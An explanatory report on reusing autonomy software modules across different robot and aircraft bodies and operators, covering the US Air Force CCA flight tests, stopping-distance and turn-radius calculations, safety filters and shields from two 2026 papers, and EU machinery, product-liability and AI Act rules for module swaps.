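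The switch shows that two separately written programs can command the same aircraft and hand over in the air. But Anduril's release, in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI*, describes months of joint preparation by the two companies' engineers, including many simulations and tests on the real computers. Anduril credits A-GRA with making this quick. That may be right, since integrating another company's flight software could easily take years, but months of preparation is still far from installing a module and flying right away.

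There is less evidence about moving software between aircraft, which is the harder part.

| Mission software | On the YFQ-42A | On the YFQ-44A |
|---|---|---|
| Sidekick (Collins Aerospace) | Flew in February 2026 | No flight reported |
| Hivemind (Shield AI) | No flight confirmed | Flew in February 2026 |
| Lattice (Anduril) | No flight reported | Flew in February 2026 |

Hivemind has flown on other machines, including a larger General Atomics drone, two target drones and a helicopter, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026). Engineers can evidently adapt it to very different aircraft. The best measure of how interchangeable it is would be how much they had to change each time, but that isn't public.

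An interface can also work perfectly while the aircraft does something dangerous. Suppose the mission software orders a hard left turn at 200 metres per second to stay out of a no-fly zone. The radius of a level turn is

r = v² / (g √(n² − 1))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. An aircraft that can pull n = 5 turns in about 830 metres, while one limited to n = 3 needs about 1,440. If engineers tuned the software on the first aircraft and allowed 900 metres for the turn, the second would fly into the zone, although it received a valid order in the right units. A heavier load on the same aircraft could have a similar effect. The February flights covered test points that the companies had chosen and rehearsed, so they can't show how the pairs behave outside them.

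### Later flights and the production decision

Later flights were more ambitious, but few details are public. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level orders, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or any details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports that Shield AI has since said the software was Hivemind.

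Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind also flew several of the drones in formation. UA.News' *US Air Force CCA drones fly in formation for first time* dates the flight to 26 October and adds that Shield AI didn't specify the number or type of aircraft. If both types took part, the flight would be the missing evidence that one program can fly both. Shield AI also expects that the Air Force will eventually be able to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. That would leave time to run a great many simulated flights with the updated software, but not to check whether the simulator predicts the effects of the update correctly.

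Both prototypes have fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target. The YFQ-44A did so in July, and *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that the YFQ-42A had fired one from its internal weapons bay. The missile weighs roughly 160 kg, so releasing it changes the aircraft's mass and balance. The flight controls have to compensate for the change, but the mission software may not need any data about it. This is an advantage of separating flight control from mission software, but it also means that a clean release is mainly evidence about the aircraft.

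The Air Force made its production decision on 17 June 2026, four months early, and chose both aircraft. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are competing to supply the software, and that the Air Force plans to name one primary provider by summer 2027. In September, Brigadier General Timothy Helfrich said that the Air Force was getting close to choosing the software, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. The winner's software will presumably have to fly both aircraft, but each contender has confirmed flights on only one. The Air Force will therefore soon need to learn how well mission software transfers between the two.

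### Contracts between components

An interface fixes the form of the messages. A component contract adds what each side promises and what it relies on. The module promises behaviour G if the body meets assumptions A, which engineers write as

A ⇒ G

For the wheeled robot from the stopping calculation, the module's contract could guarantee a stop within 0.7 metres from 1.5 m/s (G), provided that the total delay is at most 0.10 seconds and the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s² (A). The body's contract might guarantee that braking only if the module weighs less than 5 kg and sends a command every 20 milliseconds. An installer can compare the two contracts before the robot moves. The other body in the stopping calculation guarantees a delay of at most 0.25 seconds and braking of at least 1.5 m/s². Neither satisfies the module's assumptions, so the installer should reject the pair.

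Without that check, the contract doesn't ensure safety. A ⇒ G is true whenever the assumption A is false, so a module on the wrong body can drive into the obstacle without violating the contract.

A better contract would have the module read the delay and braking from the body and work out how early to brake. The same module could then work on both bodies, as long as its sensors have enough range. This is practical for a hand-written braking rule, because the rule contains numbers that can be changed for each body. A learned walking policy has no such numbers, unless its developers trained it to accept a description of the body.

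A learned policy's assumptions are also hard to list in full. Its developers can publish their domain randomisation ranges, but a policy can fail inside those ranges, as the Lite3's did when it carried a load on one side, and there are too many combinations to check them all. Testing only a low, middle and high value for each of the 17 properties that Kumar's group used would take 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, combinations. At one second of simulation each, that is about four years of simulated time. A computer cluster could run those tests, but they would cover only the properties someone had thought to list.

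The properties that nobody varied are more worrying. If the simulated floor was flat in every run, or every foot had the same grip, the policy may depend on that, and the list of training ranges won't include it. The hanging H1 may have been such a case, since nobody lists "the robot is standing on something" as an assumption until it fails. Developers can find some of these assumptions by deliberately breaking things in simulation, but they have no test for whether they have found them all.

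### How aviation and carmakers reuse components

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out a procedure for reusing software in Advisory Circular 20-148. The procedure suits components such as operating systems. The developer first gets the component approved as part of a real aircraft project, and the FAA can then issue a letter accepting it as reusable. The next aircraft maker gets credit for the work the letter covers, but still has to test the component on its own computer, using the developer's list of assumptions, limits and known faults.

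Carmakers use a similar idea, the "safety element out of context", from ISO 26262, their main functional safety standard. This is a part, such as a microcontroller, that a supplier develops before knowing which car will use it. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, and the carmaker checks each assumption against the real design. If an assumption is false, somebody has to change the part or the car, or show that the difference is harmless.

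The FAA's procedure starts from a real installation, while the automotive one can start from a hypothetical car. The FAA's starting point is safer for a learned module, because a first installation can reveal assumptions that nobody would have written down. Under both procedures, the company that builds the complete machine still does the final check, and both work best when a component's needs are few and explicit. An operating system, for example, needs a certain amount of memory and a reliable clock. A walking policy's needs are harder to state, so its developer may only be able to list the exact bodies, payloads and floors on which it was tested, and warn that it is untested on any others.

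### Runtime assurance and safety filters

If nobody can list everything a policy depends on, engineers can instead monitor its behaviour and intervene when necessary. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes this as run-time assurance. A complex function, which may be a learned one, flies the aircraft while a simpler monitor compares its behaviour with set limits. If the aircraft approaches a limit, a switch hands control to a recovery function, such as a climb away from the ground. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function thoroughly, but can accept less certainty about the complex function. The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work, and the time needed depends on the aircraft.

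A safety filter can make this kind of check on every command. Its designer chooses a function h that is positive when the robot has room to spare and zero at the edge of safety. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate of fall shrinks with it, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. A robot that starts safe and always satisfies the condition therefore stays safe. When the module's command fails the condition, the filter normally replaces it with the closest command that passes.

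For the wheeled robot, let D be the distance to the obstacle and a the braking that the filter believes is available. Ignoring delay for now,

h = D − v²/(2a)

which is the distance left over after an emergency stop. If the robot brakes at b, then dh/dt = v(b/a − 1), and the barrier condition becomes

b ≥ a (1 − αh/v)

With a = 3 m/s², α = 10 per second and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the filter lets the module drive on until h falls to 15 centimetres, 0.525 metres from the obstacle. It then requires increasingly hard braking, up to 3 m/s² at h = 0, which works on the old body.

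The new body can brake at only 1.5 m/s², so it needs 0.75 metres to stop. When the filter first intervenes, it calculates that the robot has 15 centimetres to spare, but the robot is already more than 22 centimetres short of the distance it needs. A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier, which helps but may not be enough. The table shows what happens on the new body when the filter still assumes the old body's braking.

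| α (per second) | Filter starts braking at | New body, ignoring delay | New body, with its 0.25-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 m | Hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s | Hits it at about 1.4 m/s |
| 2 | 1.125 m | Stops in time | Hits it at about 0.7 m/s |

The filter ran correctly in all four cases, but in three it allowed the collision it was meant to prevent. A cautious setting can compensate for one wrong number, but in this example it could not compensate for two wrong numbers.

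### Shared prediction, separate limits

Two papers from 2026 take nearly opposite approaches. Zhong and colleagues let robots share what a model learns about the world but keep separate safety limits for each robot. A policy or planner proposes 8 or 16 short movements, and a learned model predicts how far each would advance the task and how likely it is to end in a collision. A fixed set of checks, which the paper calls a shield, then removes any movement that would break the robot's limits on joints, speed, balance, slope or stopping distance. The learned model can only choose among the movements that remain. If none remain, the robot stops, then tries backing up and planning again, and finally asks a person for help.

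An engineer can add a robot without retraining by supplying its physical description and verifying its emergency stop again. The stopping check is especially useful because it approves a movement only if the robot can still brake safely at the end of it. A filter that checked only for immediate collisions would let the wheeled robot get too close to stop safely.

Zhong and colleagues tested the system in simulation on ten long tasks, with 600 runs of each version.

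| Version | Task success | Runs with a collision | Runs where the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Policy and shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Policy and learned prediction | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| All three | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The shield accounts for most of the reduction in collisions. Adding prediction lowered the collision rate only from 4% to 3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but the robot got stuck about half as often. Fewer stops matter because people tend to switch off a safety layer that keeps stopping the robot. The remaining collisions show that a shield depends on its map of the surroundings as well as on the robot's description.

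The group ran its software on the type of computer used onboard robots, where the shield took 14 milliseconds and a complete decision typically took 590. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers almost 90 centimetres in that time, so it makes sense that the shield never waits for the learned model. But the group did not test the system on a real robot and had not yet run its planned comparison across several robots. The case for separate limits is still strong, but it rests more on the physics of stopping and reach than on this experiment.

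### A filter that tries to transfer

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, try to make the filter itself work on a robot it has never seen. They start from a value V for each state s, which satisfies

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here h is the clearance between the robot and an obstacle, a is a movement and f gives the state that follows. V is the smallest clearance the robot will ever have if it makes the best possible moves from now on. If V is negative, a collision is unavoidable. V is too hard to compute exactly for a two-armed robot, so a network learns to estimate it from camera data and each link's position, speed and place in the arm. When the network gives the next movement a negative score, a second network supplies a safer one.

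Tabbara and colleagues tested the filters on five simulated two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls. They put a drink carton in the way and used a planner that ignored it, so that collisions would be common. They trained each filter on four of the robots and then also ran it on the fifth.

| Robot | Collisions with no filter | Filter trained on the other four robots | Filters trained on data that included this robot |
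|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 44.4% | 13.3% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 60.4% | 57.1% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 56.0% | 29.3% |
| Average | 64.1% | 49.8% | 39.8% |

On average, the transferred filter helps a new robot, but the benefit varies too much for a buyer to rely on it. Tabbara and colleagues call the Franka the clearest test, because it has seven joints in each arm and the others have six. With 250 runs per figure, chance could explain its improvement of 5.6 percentage points. Chance could also explain the increase on the Piper, but there is no sign that the transferred filter helped that robot. Filters trained with the Piper's data, however, cut its collisions by more than 40%.

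Even on average, half of the runs on a new robot still included a collision. Tabbara and colleagues say that their filter offers no formal guarantee, and they leave tests on real hardware to future work. The filter's speed would also be a problem on a real arm. The simulated robots acted every 40 milliseconds, but the complete filter took 73 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. A simulation can be paused until the filter finishes, but a real arm would need its next command before then.

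The collision rates in the two papers aren't comparable, because the tasks and obstacles differ. Still, Zhong's separation looks like the sounder basis for a product. Someone can measure a robot's stopping distance in an afternoon, so there is little reason to have a network estimate it from other robots. CrossSafe is more promising for judging which parts of a cluttered scene are dangerous, because nobody can write down a rule for that.

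### Why a filter isn't enough

A good argument for a safety filter is that no module can break its limits, however badly the module behaves, if the filter checks every command and the limits are right for the robot's body. Zhong and colleagues prove a version of this for their shield, and the proof doesn't depend on how good the learned model is.

But the proof covers only the stated limits. Zhong's group gives as examples of hazards outside them a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, a payload that changes the stopping distance, and a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. A filter also can't recognise a wrong task. A hospital robot may keep a safe distance from every wall and person while delivering the wrong patient's medicine. A fighting robot put to work in a hotel could obey its speed and torque limits while walking up to a guest and taking a fighting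 stance.

A limit on altitude or turn rate would not stop an aircraft from attacking the wrong target. The Air Force leaves the decision to fire to a human operator instead of the software. When the YFQ-44A fired its missile in July, the Lattice software received the target data and a human operator authorised the shot, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026).

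Filters also need a safe action to fall back on. A floor scrubber can stop, but an aircraft can't, and a humanoid in mid-stride has to finish the step or lower itself to the ground. The safe action and the braking figures both depend on the body, so the filter should run on the body and stay there when the module is removed. The record of the installed configuration should then include the filter's limits.

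Keeping the filter on the body also makes it easier to test. An engineer can replace the module with a program that drives the robot at a foam wall from many angles and at every permitted speed and payload. If the filter stops the robot each time using the body's own sensors, the result applies to any module within the tested weight. The operator can then reuse that result at the next swap and use the remaining trials to test the new module's behavior.

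## What must be re-checked, and who is responsible, when a module changes operator?

A safety filter on the robot's body protects people no matter who operates it, but much of a robot's safety depends on the operator. The old operator supplied the floors, tasks, maintenance and trained staff, and probably left data and passwords in the module. The new operator has to re-check all of this, even if every part of the robot stays the same. If the module also moves to another company's robot, someone has to be responsible for the combination. From January 2027, European Union law can make the buyer the legal manufacturer of the altered robot, but only if the swap requires certain kinds of protective measures. Many swaps probably won't require them, and the duty to check those swaps falls mainly on the buyer as an employer.

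### The same robot in a new workplace

A robot's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which somebody has shown it to be safe. A sale can take the robot outside that domain. The wheeled robot from the stopping calculation stops well within the 0.7 metres available on the dry floors of its first owner, a parcel company. If the buyer's loading bay is wet and braking falls from 3 to 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.71 metres and hits the obstacle at about 0.2 m/s.

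The number of people nearby matters too. Suppose the robot makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000 encounters with a person. With ten encounters a day at the parcel company, it had a 48% chance of going two years without one, and the seller could then truthfully advertise two years without an accident. With 400 encounters a day at a busy warehouse, the same robot would make a dangerous mistake about every 25 days.

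Some of the old operator's precautions may exist only as habits. The parcel company's staff may have wiped the camera at every shift change and known to stand back when the robot reversed, while the warehouse has visiting lorry drivers who have never seen the robot. The buyer should ask for both the official maintenance routine and the one staff actually followed, and compare the two sites point by point. Each difference needs either a test or a restriction, such as keeping the robot out of the wet loading bay, which may be cheaper than proving that it can stop there.

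### When a person has to take over

New staff need to know which decisions the robot makes and when they should step in. Mode confusion means believing a machine is in one mode when it is in another. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountainside near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators thought it likely that the pilots had entered 33, meaning a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the number as 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the descent rate they would have wanted.

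A module swap can create the same hazard. Suppose "pause" on the old module holds the robot still until someone presses start, but on the new one the robot moves off as soon as its path is clear. A worker who learned on the old module might pause the robot, free a jammed wheel and step aside with one hand still on the robot, which would then start moving.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets rules for operating modes and automatic restarts that apply from 20 January 2027. If a machine's modes need different protective measures, it must have a selector that locks in each position, or another way of restricting who can use certain functions. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if that creates no hazard. These rules should prevent the worst designs, but two makers can follow them and still define "pause" differently.

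People also take a long time to regain control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. In that time, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel between 3 and 39 metres. Driving is an imperfect comparison because a warehouse worker may be further from the controls than a driver, while a wheeled robot can usually stop and wait for help. The robot should stop by itself, since an operator shouldn't count on a person to prevent a collision. Each member of staff should also practise stopping and restarting the robot with the new module before the first shift.

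### What the last operator leaves in the module

A used module can contain its last operator's maps, recordings and passwords, and a factory reset may not remove them. For *Amazon Echo Dot or the Reverberating Secrets of IoT Devices* (2021), Giese and Noubir bought 86 used smart speakers and found that the previous owners had never reset 61% of them. Even after a reset, the researchers could recover data such as Wi-Fi passwords, because the reset did not physically erase the memory chip. Robot modules generally use the same kind of memory. The best protection is to encrypt the storage from the start, so that destroying the key makes the data unreadable.

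| Left in the module | Why it matters | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Maps and taught routes | They are wrong for the new site and reveal the layout of the old one | The old operator archives them, then erases them |
| Camera and sound recordings | They show identifiable staff and visitors | The old operator keeps those of any incident and erases the rest |
| Learned adjustments | They fit the old site, staff or robot | Return to the developer's released version, or hand them over as a separate version with its own tests |
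| No-go zones and speed limits | Erasing them may restore a faster default | Hand over a written list, and set new limits before the first drive |
| Accounts and remote-control keys | A former user may still be able to command the robot | Cancel them all and issue new ones |
| Fault and safety logs | They may be the only record of past behaviour | The old operator keeps a copy and hands over another without personal data |

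Learned adjustments are the hardest to judge. Suppose a module gradually reduces the gap it leaves around people because the parcel company's trained staff always step aside. The smaller gap may have been harmless there, but it would put visitors at the buyer's site at risk if they don't move. A buyer who can't tell what the module has learned should restore the released version, which at least has known test results.

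Erasing everything from the module would be a mistake. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a machine must be able to keep a log of interventions and of new safety software versions for five years after each upload. If its behaviour evolves by itself, it must also keep data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems for a year. The regulation has no rule for a log stored in a part that leaves the machine. If the parcel company sells the module without copying the log, its old robot loses the record, and if the company also wipes the module before the sale, nobody has the record. The regulation also limits the use of these logs to showing national authorities that the machine complies, so a buyer who wants them should have the sale contract include them.

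### A warehouse fits a used module to another company's robot

In this hypothetical case, a Dutch warehouse buys a used module from a German parcel company in March 2027. The developer first sold the module in 2025. The warehouse's technician fits it to a new wheeled robot from a different maker, in place of the robot's original computer.

The module's developer and the robot's maker are each the manufacturer of what they sold, and the parcel company is the seller. The warehouse is the new operator, and it is also the integrator because its technician combined the module and the robot. It may also become a manufacturer if the law treats the swap as a substantial modification. If the warehouse had hired an engineering firm to fit the module, that role could fall to the firm. Contracts need to use the word "operator" carefully, because the Machinery Regulation applies it to anyone who installs,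 runs, cleans or repairs a machine.

The module doesn't fit neatly into any of the regulation's categories. A "safety component" can be software alone, but it must be designed to perform a safety function, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A module that does all the driving probably doesn't qualify, although it may contain a separate program for detecting people that could. "Interchangeable equipment" is a device that an operator adds to change a machine's function. A module that makes a manually driven truck drive itself might count, but one that replaces another module for the same job wouldn't.

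The term "partly completed machinery" fits some robots better than it fits modules. A robot sold without a computer can't do a job, so whoever adds the module completes the machine and must assess all of it, even if only their own company will use it. The law already treats a robot as complete if it lacks only the application software its maker intended. The warehouse's robot was also complete, because it came with its own computer.

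European law also does not require a general inspection of used modules. According to the regulation's recitals, which set out its purpose, it covers second-hand products only when they come from outside the EU. The German module therefore needs no new assessment when the parcel company sells it. The same module from an American company would have to comply as if it were new, if the regulation covers it at all.

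### When is a swap a substantial modification?

The European Union's definition has four conditions, and a change must meet all of them:

- Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on sale or into use.
- The machine's manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

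The warehouse's swap clearly meets the first condition. It also meets the second if the robot's manufacturer never approved the module. The module developer's claim that the module works with any robot makes no difference, because the test is what the robot's manufacturer planned. The swap meets the third condition if this is the robot with the slow computer and weak brakes, because that robot can't stop in time at full speed, which increases the risk.

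The last condition depends on what it takes to make the robot safe.

| Remedy | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Limit the speed to 1 m/s in the module's settings | Not a substantial modification |
| Add a laser scanner and connect it to the robot's safety controller | Substantial modification |
| Widen the base because the module makes the robot top-heavy | Substantial modification |

At 1 m/s the robot can stop in time, but anyone with access to the settings could remove the speed limit. The scanner is harder to defeat, but choosing it would give the warehouse all the duties of a manufacturer, which discourages the warehouse from doing so. A lawyer could argue that a software speed limit is also a protective device, since the recitals accept that safety components can be digital. No court has settled this because the regulation doesn't apply yet.

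The definition has a larger gap for learned behaviour. If a policy drives too close to people or misjudges a heavy load, the right remedy may be to retrain it or stop using it. Neither remedy adds a guard or a stronger frame, so a swap that makes the robot more dangerous might not count as a substantial modification. The European Union's recitals describe the last condition more broadly, as a need for "new significant protective measures". A court might rely on that wording to cover more swaps, but the narrower definition is the binding text.

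If the modification is substantial, the warehouse must assess the risks, prepare technical documentation, declare that the robot complies and attach the CE mark. It must keep the documents for at least ten years. It can usually do the assessment itself, but an outside body must take part if machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. The regulation doesn't define that phrase, which would cover a module that retrains itself on site but probably not a policy that never changes. The adaptive walking policy on the A1 robot falls between these cases because its behaviour adjusts while its weights stay fixed.

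The warehouse may struggle to write this documentation, since only the module's developer knows how it trained the policy. Manufacturers must show their technical documentation to the authorities on request, but the regulation gives a second-hand buyer no similar right to see it. Detailed standards may also be missing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised that, until official European standards for the regulation appear, companies must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, should also consider the state of science and technology.

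If the modification isn't substantial, the warehouse still has duties as an employer. The EU's Directive 2009/104/EC, on work equipment, requires employers to provide suitable equipment and to have competent people inspect it after modifications and other events that could make it unsafe. These duties fill much of the gap in protection for workers. But the directive doesn't specify how to test a learned policy, so the warehouse would have to choose its own revalidation tests.

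### Who pays if the robot injures someone?

Suppose the robot hits a visiting lorry driver. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, lets injured people claim compensation for defective products without proving negligence. They must still prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It can cover the driver's injuries, but not damage to stock that the warehouse uses only for business.

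If the swap was a substantial modification, the warehouse counts as the manufacturer of a new product, and the driver can claim compensation from it. This applies even though the warehouse never sold the robot, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use, according to the text quoted by DataGuidance, a legal information service. The warehouse can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part the swap didn't affect, such as a wheel that was already cracked.

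The driver might also claim from the module's developer, but the module stopped in time on its old robot, so the developer could deny that it is defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect in any reasonably foreseeable use. A developer that advertised the module for every robot could hardly call this use unforeseeable, and a warning in the manual wouldn't by itself make a defective product safe. A developer that approved three robots and prevented the module from starting on any other would have a much better defence. The robot's maker has a good defence too, since its brakes performed as specified and it had no control over the swap.

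The directive might not make any of these companies liable. It uses its own broad test for substantial modifications, which includes any change to a product's risk profile, only where product safety law has no test. The gap in the Machinery Regulation therefore probably carries over to the directive. If the warehouse had set the speed limit and someone later removed it, the swap might not count as a substantial modification. If the module also wasn't defective in itself, the driver would have to prove negligence under national law.

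A claim against the developer over a module first sold in 2025 would probably fall under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But if the warehouse substantially modified the robot in 2027, the new directive would cover the modified robot.

A developer that still controls the module after selling it can be liable for more. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, a manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was a software update, or a missing update, within its control. Several companies can also be liable for the same damage. The European Union also says that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. A developer whose module learned to pass too close to people therefore couldn't avoid liability simply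 by blaming the parcel company's staff.

Whether a company kept the logs can decide a case. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they should presume the product is defective if the company refuses or if the product lacks logging that the law requires.

The companies can agree in advance who bears the cost. A National Law Review article on the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing suggests that each team should answer for its robot's conduct, whether or not anyone instructed or foresaw it. A sale contract could likewise make the warehouse responsible for pairing the module with the robot, and the developer responsible for faults already in the module. That would prevent a long argument between them, but it couldn't take away the driver's right to claim compensation.

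### What the AI Act now requires of robots

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves most regulation of high-risk AI in machinery to machinery law. Previously, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was going to impose its own duties. The change has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. In principle, manufacturers no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The warehouse's swap in March 2027 may well take place before those requirements apply.

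The Omnibus also has its own definition of a safety component, which covers parts meant to reduce risks to people or property and parts whose failure would endanger them. If the module is the only thing that can stop a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s, it should qualify. If an independent scanner on the body always stops the robot in time, the developer could argue that the module's failure endangers nobody. A safety filter on the body could therefore change the module's legal category as well as the risk. A safety component normally counts as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment.

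Buyers also lost some useful help when machinery moved. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the Omnibus requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The warehouse needs this help from the module's developer. But the duty, in Article 25 of the AI Act, no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery, and it isn't on the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over. The Commission might still add a similar duty, since it has to keep protection consistent with the AI Act. Until it does, the buyer should ask for this help in the contract.

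Under the AI Act, companies that use AI must also help their staff understand it, though they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Oddly, read literally, this duty covers a warehouse whose module isn't high-risk, but not one whose module is high-risk as part of a machine. A robot that also monitored workers' performance could be high-risk for that reason, and the fuller AI Act duties would then apply from 2 December 2027.

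### Two industry standards and a military directive

Outside EU law, ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, and UL 4600 covers the safety of autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons with autonomous functions.

| Rules | Who has to follow them | Where a module swap falls |
|---|---|---|
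| Machinery Regulation | Companies in the EU, from 20 January 2027 | Covered if it finishes an incomplete machine or is a substantial modification |
| Product Liability Directive | Companies, through national law | Depends on a defect, or on the same test of modification |
| AI Act after the Omnibus | Companies in the EU | Mostly left to machinery law |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | A change to the robot's application, which the integrator must assess |
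| UL 4600 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | A change that may undermine the safety case |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Department of Defense | Needs testing if it changes a weapon system, and sometimes new senior approval |

ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for the complete application, including the tool, the workpieces and the space around the robot. The integrator must assess the complete application, so the robot's own certificate is not enough. The same principle should apply to a module swap, but ISO 10218 is written for industrial robot arms and gives little guidance on testing a learned policy. The warehouse's wheeled robot would more likely come under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless trucks.

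UL 4600 is the best fit for a change of operator. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for its intended use. The developer must keep it up to date. At the parcel company, the safety case might have included the claim that only trained staff come near the robot, with the site's access rules as evidence. That claim stops being true when the robot moves to a warehouse with visiting drivers, even though no part has changed. Whoever maintains the safety case must then find new evidence or add a restriction. However, UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark, so a weak argument can still follow its structure. A buyer also may not get to see the seller's safety case.

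Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. That list doesn't include the machine carrying the software, so the same software could perhaps move to a different aircraft for the same mission without new senior approval.

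A US Department of Defense directive requires the military departments to test any changes made to a weapon after its initial operational testing. They must also watch for changes in design or operating environment that call for more tests. These rules cover both a new body and a new operator's surroundings, so they are clearer on this point than the EU's machinery rules. But the directive excludes unarmed vehicles, so it would not cover an Army supply truck with a removable driving kit.
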